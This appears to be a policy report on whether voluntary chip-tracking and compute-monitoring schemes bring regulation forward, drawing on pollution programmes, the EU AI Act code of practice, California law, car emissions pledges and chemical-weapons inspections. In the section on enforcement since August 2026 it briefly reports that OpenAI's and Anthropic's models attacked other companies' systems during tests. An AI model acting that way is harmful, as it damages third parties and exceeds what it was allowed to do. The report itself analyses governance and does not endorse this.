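Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced all three groups' support for much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they presumably know more about the issues than the average voter and have more practice at doubting companies. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

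This last result creates a dilemma for compute monitoring. A scheme needs high coverage to be useful, and high coverage also gives a later law the most to build on. But if Malhotra and colleagues are right, an industry-wide scheme also does the most to make a law seem unnecessary.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted when they had just read about a voluntary programme. Real officials also hear from the programme's critics and from rival companies, and they have months to change their minds. A small shift in average support may not change a vote in a legislature where most members have already decided. The experiments also couldn't measure one possible benefit of the programmes, teaching people how to comply.

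### Did the voluntary programmes work?

A voluntary scheme must change what companies do if it is to prepare anyone for a law, though it can reassure legislators without changing anything. The share of voluntary programmes that change company behaviour is therefore a useful indication of how often such programmes could bring enforcement forward.

The best-known study concerns Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in ten years, and the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Nash, who surveyed codes of this kind, writes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

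Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks and had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with the rest of the industry between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They took emissions from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report, and gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

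Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than non-members did, by about a ninth of a standard deviation per year. In absolute terms, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members.

Joining Responsible Care does not appear to have made firms improve faster, but the data don't show that it made them worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, and their models explained only a small part of the variation. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, or have already made the easy improvements. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period, and King and Lenox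 mention that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

King and Lenox think that membership can act as a smoke screen. Without a programme, companies would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something about each from its response. When they all sign the same code, the good and bad ones look alike. A neocloud that tells inspectors it runs Nvidia's tracking software might benefit equally whether or not it has installed it on every machine.

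Studies of the US government's 33/50 programme disagree more sharply. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Total releases fell by more than half, ahead of schedule. But the baseline was three years before the programme began, so the programme can't have caused all of the reduction, and researchers have argued ever since about how much of the rest it caused.

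- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found that the programme significantly reduced their releases.
- Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, set aside two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway, and corrected for which plants chose to join. In several industries, the programme then had no benefit.
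- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, attributed the fall in releases to a trend that was independent of the programme.
- Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, did find that participants polluted less. They also found that regulators rewarded participants with less scrutiny, and that firms joined partly in the hope of this.

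The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the programme, and Nvidia's timeline presents the same difficulty. The two sceptical studies seem more persuasive on the headline figure, because a phase-out required by law shouldn't count as a voluntary success. The finding by Innes and Sam matters because regulators who inspect participants less often can use their time elsewhere. That is sensible if participants really are cleaner, but otherwise it helps cheats.

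When a company joins may also matter. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) examined Climate Challenge, under which US electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states than late joiners and non-participants did, and were better connected to the trade association. Late joiners cooperated more symbolically, doing less to back up their promises. The emissions of participants and non-participants didn't differ significantly between 1995 and 2000, so a few serious early members were not enough to make the programme as a whole succeed.

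Early joiners in such a programme are a poor guide to what later ones will do. Even if the first ten neoclouds to adopt a tracking scheme do so thoroughly, the fiftieth may not.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what makes companies keep such promises, using data on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to police themselves. They were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Self-regulation therefore appeared to work best where ordinary enforcement was already strong. However, facilities weren't randomly assigned to heavy or light scrutiny, so unmeasured differences between them might explain some of these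 results.

### Which kinds of scheme would speed up enforcement?

Companies act when threatened with legislation, but the bargaining example shows that they do very little if the threat is weak. Legislators also have to keep the threat in place after companies announce a scheme. Otherwise, the companies' cheapest option is to announce one and then do as little as possible. It would be better to tie the threat to results, so that companies could avoid a law only by achieving most of what it was for.

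Segerson (1998), in *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, models a policy of this kind for farms that pollute rivers. The government shares the cost of voluntary measures and threatens compulsory controls or taxes if water quality misses a target set in advance. A version for chips might make tracking compulsory in January 2029 unless companies can verify the location of 95% of the chips they have exported since 2027. Companies could still prevent the mandate, but they would have to track their chips to do so.

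A clause that makes the scheme compulsory on a fixed date, whatever happens, goes further. In the worked example, the company would then pay 20 if it waited and 2 + 14 = 16 if it prepared. Because the law is coming anyway, the company gains nothing by merely looking cooperative and does better to use the voluntary period to prepare.

Either clause has to be in a law, so neither can shorten the wait for one, which is the period that grows when voluntary schemes forestall legislation. A clause might make the law easier to pass, because legislators could agree on a date and leave the technical method until companies had tried a few. But legislators can also postpone the date, and companies that find it inconvenient will ask them to. A fixed date could also arrive before anyone has a method that works, which is the chip industry's standing objection to the Chip Security Act. A date with a published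 trial beforehand answers that objection better than a date alone.

Sanctions within a voluntary scheme are a partial substitute. A trade association is badly placed to impose them, because competition law often restricts how far rivals may punish each other, as King and Lenox note. They suggest that "informed outsiders" should impose them instead. These could be a regulator, independent certifiers, or campaigners and journalists who publish how each firm performs. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's safety body, which could rely on a federal regulator to punish operators that ignored it.

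The later history of Responsible Care fits this advice. In 2002, an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). King's later summary, Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, reports that the more effective schemes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance.

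A chip-tracking scheme could adopt the outside checks without waiting for Congress. Nvidia could let an independent auditor compare its sales records with the signed location reports and publish how many chips were missing. This would make the scheme a better trial run for a law. A poor scheme would also be less likely to forestall a law, which may be why companies rarely volunteer for such audits.

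### How far does evidence about pollution apply to chips?

The chemical industry's incentives apply fairly well to chips. A chip company facing a possible law has the same reasons as a chemical company to forestall it, prepare for it or do both. In either industry, voters and officials can also mistake a scheme's existence for its success. The effects may differ in size, though, because the politics of national security are different. A legislator who thinks smuggled chips help the Chinese military may be harder to reassure than one deciding about packaging waste.

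A serious voluntary scheme is also more likely for AI chips than it was for chemicals, because Nvidia has most of the market. Responsible Care had to coordinate well over a hundred firms, while Nvidia can make tracking a condition of sale without persuading its rivals. Economists have long argued that voluntary action is easier when one member of a group has so much at stake that it will do more than its share, and Nvidia is an extreme case. But its dominance may also lead legislators to treat its scheme as the whole industry's, even though it leaves out AMD's and Google's chips.

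Partial participation is much less useful against smuggling than against pollution. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that a voluntary agreement with an industry-wide target can survive free riders, because some firms will still find it worthwhile to join. For example, ten firms might face a tax that would cost them 20 each unless they spend a total of 60 on pollution control. Four firms could spend 15 each and still be better off than with the tax. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then have to spend 20 each and might as well accept the tax. The remaining six firms pay nothing, but the industry still meets the government's target.

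Results from voluntary pollution programmes probably overstate how well voluntary chip tracking would work. Cuts at one factory can offset pollution from another, but tracking an honest reseller's chips doesn't make up for the ones a dishonest reseller ships to Shenzhen. Smugglers will also move their business to resellers that don't track, so a scheme that covers 80% of sales might stop much less than 80% of diversion.

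Chemical companies promised to control their own emissions, while Nvidia's scheme mainly monitors its customers. Nvidia could therefore be a stricter supervisor than a trade association, which has to discipline the members who fund it. But Nvidia also earns money from every sale, including sales of chips that are later diverted, so it isn't quite the disinterested outsider that King and Lenox had in mind.

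King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because a law already required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they had joined. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Compute has no such database, so if Nvidia reports in 2028 that its participating customers have lost few chips, researchers will have no comparable figures for customers who did not take part.

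## How do standards agreed early make later compliance easier?

Regulators need comparable figures as much as researchers do. Suppose Nvidia reports a chip as verified if it has responded to a landmark in the past month, while AMD requires a response every day. An official who reads both companies' reports can't tell whose customers are losing more chips. Somebody has to settle definitions like this before a regulator can enforce a monitoring duty, and much of that work can start without a law.

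### What has to exist first

| What enforcement needs | Example for compute monitoring | Who can prepare it without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Who counts as the user of a cluster that a customer sublets | Anyone can draft them, but only the state can make them binding |
| A method of measurement | How many delay readings make a valid location check | Chip makers, cloud providers and researchers, through shared trials |
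| A reporting format | Fields that let an official match a chip in Malaysia to an export record | Industry, preferably with the agency that will receive the reports |
| Tested software | An agent that works across several generations of chip | Chip makers and cloud providers |
| Trained auditors | People who can recognise a dummy server | Audit firms and universities, if they expect paying clients |
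| Officials who can read the results | Staff who know what a failed check means | Outsiders can train them, but only the government can hire them |

Civil society can contribute to early standards. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, had worked for years on how developers should document their models before the EU adopted a standard form for that documentation.

Early work saves time only if it shortens the longest sequence of steps before enforcement. Suppose that after a law passes, agreeing on a reporting format takes 6 months. Companies then need 9 months to build the software, while auditors need 12 months to train on the format, so enforcement can begin after 18 months. If the companies had the software ready on the first day, enforcement would still take 18 months because it would have to wait for the auditors. Agreeing on the format before the law passes would cut the wait to 12 months.

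### Four routes from a voluntary standard to a legal duty

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a published standard and makes it compulsory. BIS could then require location checks in a few lines instead of writing the technical rules itself. But US federal agencies have to name a particular edition, and later revisions don't bind anyone until the agency updates its rule. That could be a problem for location checks if smugglers improve their methods faster than BIS updates its regulations.

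EU product law mostly uses a presumption of conformity. The law states a general requirement, a standards body works out the technical details, and regulators presume that a company following the standard complies. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the requirement. This leaves room for better techniques, although most companies will probably follow the standard because it needs no further justification.

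A safe harbour gives companies that follow a standard some protection from penalties or lawsuits. This can win their support for a law, but if the standard is poor, the public loses a legal remedy and gets little in return.

Governments can also write a standard into the contracts they sign or the licences they grant. BIS could require foreign data centres that want a licence to submit location reports in an agreed format, much as it already requires inventory logs from those with a standing authorisation. This may not need a new act of Congress, but it wouldn't cover anyone who never applies.

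### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act called for a code of practice to explain how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. Because the law came before the code, the code can't show whether voluntary standards bring legislation forward, but it is more useful as evidence about the later intervals.

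The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. The process included three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions, according to the Commission. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models and requires them to keep a written framework for managing severe risks.

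About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight companies, most of them little known, had left the list and one had joined. It is unclear whether the eight withdrew or turned out not to need the code. No leading Chinese developer was on either list.

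All providers must obey the Act, but signing the code changes how they prove compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on checking that companies that adhere to the code follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter has to prove compliance with that part of the law in some other way. The benefit of signing is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for formal European standards. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until those standards exist. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that observers also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign.

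### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. The AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories. In July 2026 the taskforce discussed how information about models in real use could help companies assess risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

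On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on how it tests models and runs proceedings that may lead to a fine took effect eight days later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

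The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

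Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the Commission had demanded information from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models attacked other companies' systems during tests. By late November, the Commission had asked both more questions, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The steps made public so far are all requests for information, so nobody yet knows how well the code will hold up in a dispute over a fine.

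The code's terms still need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turned a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing severe risks, into a detailed checklist because companies needed clarification. It appeared in October 2026, 15 months after the code came out and almost three months after enforcement began. A standard for location checks would probably need a similar period of questions and corrections, which is a good reason to publish one early.

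### Were the signatories readier?

Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't sent safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. According to Mondaq, the companies that received copyright questions had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. So cooperating seems to have given the AI Office less reason to write to a company. But this is almost circular, since the AI Office was bound to question the companies it hadn't heard from. The Commission had also promised to treat signatories differently, so they might receive fewer requests even if they were no better prepared.

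Companies' own statements don't help much either. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the code, but the company would be unlikely to announce that they didn't. Signing the code evidently didn't prevent the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, although a company can be well prepared to answer a regulator's questions and still lose control of a model.

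A useful test would be whether Meta took longer than a signatory of similar size, such as Google, to answer the same questions, and whether the AI Office had to ask Meta for more corrections. No such comparison is public. Any difference could also reflect the extra help that signatories received. EUbusiness reported that the AI Office would spend the first year working closely with providers, particularly those that adhered to the code.

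The AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, offer better evidence. The EU has postponed most of these rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up their enforcement authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had a code of practice ready, kept their original dates.

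This comparison supports early standards, but the difference could also have other causes. A single office supervises a small number of large model providers, while 27 countries have to supervise high-risk systems in hospitals, schools, banks and elsewhere. Some of the 16-month delay would probably have happened even if the standards had been ready.

### California's safety frameworks and outside auditors

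Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voluntarily published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, Anthropic in September 2023 and the other two over the next eight months. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework from 1 January 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

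The duty took effect only about three months after the signature. That would have been very little time to create a risk framework, but companies that already had one could plausibly comply. This is what we would expect if voluntary work makes it easier to comply with a later law.

However, SB 53 mostly requires what the largest developers were already doing. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits. It would also have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough compute to train a leading model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 contains neither requirement. Newsom had other objections to SB 1047, so the voluntary frameworks may not explain why these requirements were left out. Still, California now requires the frameworks that developers were already publishing but not the customer checks, which few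 companies had publicly tested.

Developers also still largely decide what their frameworks contain. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Under the law, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside verification and auditors. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. The effect of this safe harbour would depend heavily on how strict the certifiers were. AB 1405 began as a plan for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register lets a regulator see who the auditors are and gives auditors something to lose, though it doesn't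 make them competent.

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so the auditors could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Congress may eventually do more. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is redrafting the FRONTIER Act to require audits when developers use AI systems to build new ones. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict.

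### How should developers count training compute?

Standards for measuring training compute are more developed than those for most other parts of monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief on how to measure it in 2024. The European Commission followed with guidelines in July 2025. Under these, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

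The guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware, like the estimate from a cloud bill earlier. The other starts from the design of the model. For a standard language model, it is roughly:

compute (FLOP) = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

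The two methods are useful together because different companies hold the inputs. If an auditor estimates 6 × 10^25 from the cloud bill and the developer declares 3.6 × 10^25, the auditor can ask about the difference, which might come from experiments, a second model or a false declaration. The guidelines accept an error of about 30%, which matters only near a threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 could have used from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, so it can't be sure it is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

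The EU and California count different things as training compute. The AI Act's total includes compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model, but not artificial data. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating data. It would report 1.1 × 10^26 to the EU, but could argue in California that it had used only 9 × 10^25, which is below the state's 10^26 threshold. An agreed counting method would remove this discrepancy if both governments adopted it.

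### Attestation has standards, but location and usage reports don't

Several open standards already cover remote attestation. In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design (RFC 9334). It separates the device that makes a signed statement from the verifier that checks it and the party that relies on the result. For chip tracking, these could be a GPU, Nvidia's attestation service and BIS. With these roles separated, an auditor or BIS could run its own verifier instead of relying on Nvidia's, if Nvidia supplied the reference data. Another standard, SPDM, sets out how a component proves its identity and the state of its software. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have also backed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its keys.

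A later standard for the signed statements, RFC 9711 (2025), has a field for latitude and longitude, but the device fills it in, so the position is easy to fake. The standard has no dedicated field for a delay measured by a landmark, though somebody could add one fairly easily.

Agreeing on when a chip counts as missing would be harder. Suppose 10,000 honest chips report once a week and each report has a 1% chance of failing. About 100 will fail every week. If investigators wait for four failures in a row from the same chip, and the failures are independent, false alarms almost disappear, but a smuggler has a month before anyone looks. In practice, chips in the same building often fail together, so only trials on real networks can show how many failures investigators should wait for. Companies could run those trials now. They would also have to settle where the landmarks go, who certifies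 them, and how a registry records a resale.

Usage reports need rules on what level of utilisation to assume, how to treat different number formats, how to add up the compute of related customers, and how long to keep records. Heim and colleagues thought industry-led, privacy-preserving standards could help build trust in an international scheme. There is some interest in such cooperation. In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments signed a declaration in Paris in which the companies promised to develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and the declaration is mainly about testing models rather than tracking chips.

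Checking the reports is a separate job from receiving them. Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter warning that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The AI Office has some of the expertise it would need, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

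### Will the largest companies write the standards for themselves?

Companies that write a standard can make it fit their own products. If BIS required Fleet Intelligence, AMD's customers could not comply, and data centres would have another reason to buy from Nvidia. The risk is greater for chips than for AI models because Nvidia has so much of the chip market. A standard could avoid this by specifying a result, such as proof that a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark, with a stated rate of error. Any company whose chips could pass the test could then use its own software.

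For small firms, the problem is that part of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a reporting system costs $1 million a year to run, that is 0.01% of revenue for a cloud company with sales of $10 billion and 5% for one with $20 million. Thresholds help, and both the EU's safety chapter and SB 53 apply only to the largest developers. But a location scheme can't exempt small resellers, because smugglers would use them. Free software and a simple format would work better there.

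The EU code gives some support to both sides of the argument about capture. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that Virkkunen praised the code as co-designed by AI stakeholders and aligned with their needs. Campaigners complained that big companies had privileged access to the drafting. But the companies didn't write the code themselves, small firms and civil society also took part, and Meta thought the result too strict to sign. We can't tell from this how demanding the code would have been without the companies' involvement. Companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as how often a healthy chip fails to respond, so excluding them would probably produce a standard that didn't work.

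A low standard is harder to guard against. Companies most readily agree to what they already do, and a law based on their agreement can take effect quickly because it changes so little. SB 53's three months seem less impressive for that reason. One remedy is to let industry decide how to measure and have the government set the threshold. For instance, chip makers could agree on how to convert a delay into a distance, while BIS decided how close to a landmark a chip must be and how many missed reports should trigger an inspection. The AI Act already does something similar for training compute, since the threshold is in the law and the Commission can change it without changing how compute is counted.

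## What happened when other industries moved from voluntary monitoring to law?

European carmakers, chemical companies and makers of synthetic DNA all accepted some kind of checking before a law required it. They are useful comparisons for AI chips because public records show when each step happened, and because binding rules followed, at least in part, so we can see what those rules took from the voluntary phase. But choosing cases where binding rules followed biases the sample. It leaves out voluntary schemes that persuaded a legislature not to act, so these three cases probably understate how often such schemes prevent a law.

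### European cars: a voluntary target with compulsory data

In March 1998 ACEA, the association of European carmakers, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. This was 25% less than the 1995 average of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach the same figure by 2009. Each pledge covered the association's cars as a whole, so no single company had a target it could be accused of missing.

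Under an EU decision of June 2000, national governments, rather than the carmakers, had to report the emissions of newly registered cars, and the Commission published the results every year. The carmakers' pledges specified which official laboratory test would count (European Commission, 2010). When the test procedure changed, the Commission corrected the figures by 0.7% to keep them comparable, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010).

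The table compares ACEA's results, from the European Commission, with a steady path from 186 grams to 140.

| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Steady path to the target (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 186 |
| 2000 | 169.2 | 168.3 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157.7 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 147.1 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 143.5 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140 |

ACEA had also set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. It beat that target despite being about 5 grams behind the steady path, so the target was too easy to serve as a warning. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reports that in June 2005 the Commission announced that carmakers had cut emissions by 11.8% between 1995 and 2003. Just Auto's *Belgium* then quoted an unnamed Commission source, who said that people inside the Commission widely expected the industry to miss the 2008 target, but that it was "politically incorrect to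 say it". The source predicted 145 to 148 grams, which proved too optimistic.

The Commission proposed a binding law on 19 December 2007, according to IEEP's *CO2 from passenger cars* (2022), and the EU adopted it on 23 April 2009. The new average was 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer now had a target of its own, based on the weight of its cars:

target (g/km) = 130 + 0.0457 × (average weight in kg − 1,372)

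If a company's cars weighed 1,572 kg on average, they could therefore emit an average of about 139 grams. A company that exceeded its target faced a fine of up to €95 per car for each extra gram.

The monitoring data almost certainly made this law quicker to write and apply. According to its preamble, the European Union regulation builds on the existing system for measuring emissions. Lawmakers could hardly have chosen a formula like this without years of figures on the weight and emissions of new cars. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) explains that reporting under the regulation replaced the old scheme from 2010. The data also let the EU see before the deadline that the pledge was failing, and it adopted the regulation several months before the Commission published the 2008 figures.

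It is harder to say whether the pledge delayed the law. The law took 16 months from proposal to adoption. A proposal made in March 1998 and handled at the same speed would have become law in July 1999, almost ten years earlier. The delay was probably shorter than that, because the EU would first have had to collect the data, and countries with large car industries would have resisted. But the pledge gave the Commission a reason to wait, and the Commission took more than two years to propose a law after its officials began to expect the pledge to fail. The pledge seems likely to have delayed the law by several years, while the data probably sped it up by one or two.

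The EU passed the law because the pledge was visibly failing and its own climate ambitions were growing in 2007. ACEA's average fell by 12.2 grams in the seven years to 2007, then by 11.9 grams in the next two, to 145.1 in 2009. The recession and subsidies for scrapping old cars also pushed buyers towards smaller models, so the faster fall wasn't due to the law alone. JAMA and KAMA also narrowly missed their 2009 target, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams. By then, the European Commission (2009) had stopped checking progress towards the pledges because the regulation had superseded them.

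The law inherited a seriously flawed laboratory test from the voluntary phase. Carmakers improved their results on the test more than they cut emissions on the road, and the EU began to replace it only in 2017. BIS could have the same problem if it adopts a location test that companies have learned to pass.

### Chemical weapons: inspections without a law to allow them

A ban on chemical weapons needed inspectors in ordinary factories, because some ingredients of mustard gas and nerve agents also go into products such as ink and pesticides. Diplomats had discussed draft treaties since the 1970s, and UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) indicates that verification had become a central question in the talks by the early 1980s. In 1984 the United States proposed mandatory "challenge inspections", in which one country could demand a search of a suspicious site in another.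 The world's chemical industry took an active part in the talks from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty.

Nobody knew how many inspectors the Chemical Weapons Convention would need. In a study of the future inspectorate, Canada (1987) found this the hardest thing to estimate without trial inspections of existing plants. Governments then ran such trials, some with the help of chemical companies. According to the US government page *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data and carry out verification experiments. In February 1991 Germany and Britain reported on two joint practice challenge inspections to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. New Zealand reported on its own trial the same month. A year later Australia told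 the Conference about a trial at a lower-risk plant and a survey of its chemical industry.

The trials seem to have been most useful for protecting secrets. Under the treaty's rules on "managed access", the host of a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove papers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. It may also ask them to test samples only for whether listed chemicals are present, so the analysis doesn't reveal a commercial recipe. Britain's practice inspections did much to develop this approach. But negotiators also had political reasons to limit access, so we can't be sure how different the rules would have been without the trials.

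The treaty's rules are also lighter for ordinary plants than for dangerous ones. Inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a plant that makes the more sensitive commercial chemicals, but only 24 hours at one that makes common ones. Inspections of plants that made no listed chemicals could not start until the treaty's fourth year. The chairman's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (Conference on Disarmament, 1992) presents industry verification as one part of a compromise package, so the trials informed the political bargain but did not determine its terms.

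The agreement itself resulted more from world events. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, the Cold War was ending, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a small stockpile. The treaty opened for signature on 13 January 1993, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and took effect on 29 April 1997.

International inspectors first visited a commercial plant in the United States in May 2000, more than seven years after the treaty was signed. The chemical industry was not the main obstacle. Its trade association, which also ran Responsible Care, supported the treaty, and US officials had shown companies draft declaration forms at seminars in 1993. Companies also had a commercial reason to want the United States in the treaty, because its rules are enforced partly through trade sanctions, as the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro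 told its clients in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

But the treaty gave foreign inspectors no power under American law to enter a private plant against its owner's wishes, and companies wanted legal protection for their trade secrets. Congress passed the necessary act about 18 months after the treaty took effect. It was delayed partly because Congress had attached an earlier version to a bill imposing sanctions over Iran's missiles, which President Clinton vetoed. The Commerce Department took another 14 months to issue its rules, and inspections began about five months later.

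Even if every company had been ready in 1997, inspections could have started only a few months sooner. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. In this case, early cooperation helped produce workable inspection rules but did very little to shorten the wait for the legal power to use them.

### Synthetic DNA: seventeen years from protocol to policy

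Researchers can order DNA online by uploading a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecules and mails them. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian invented a company and had a 78-unit fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The story showed that many suppliers did not always check what they were selling (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

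That summer, seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on common precautions and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards and said that federal research money should go only to buyers who used compliant suppliers. A government working group set up the following June preferred voluntary guidance because it would be easy to update and would not need a regulator.

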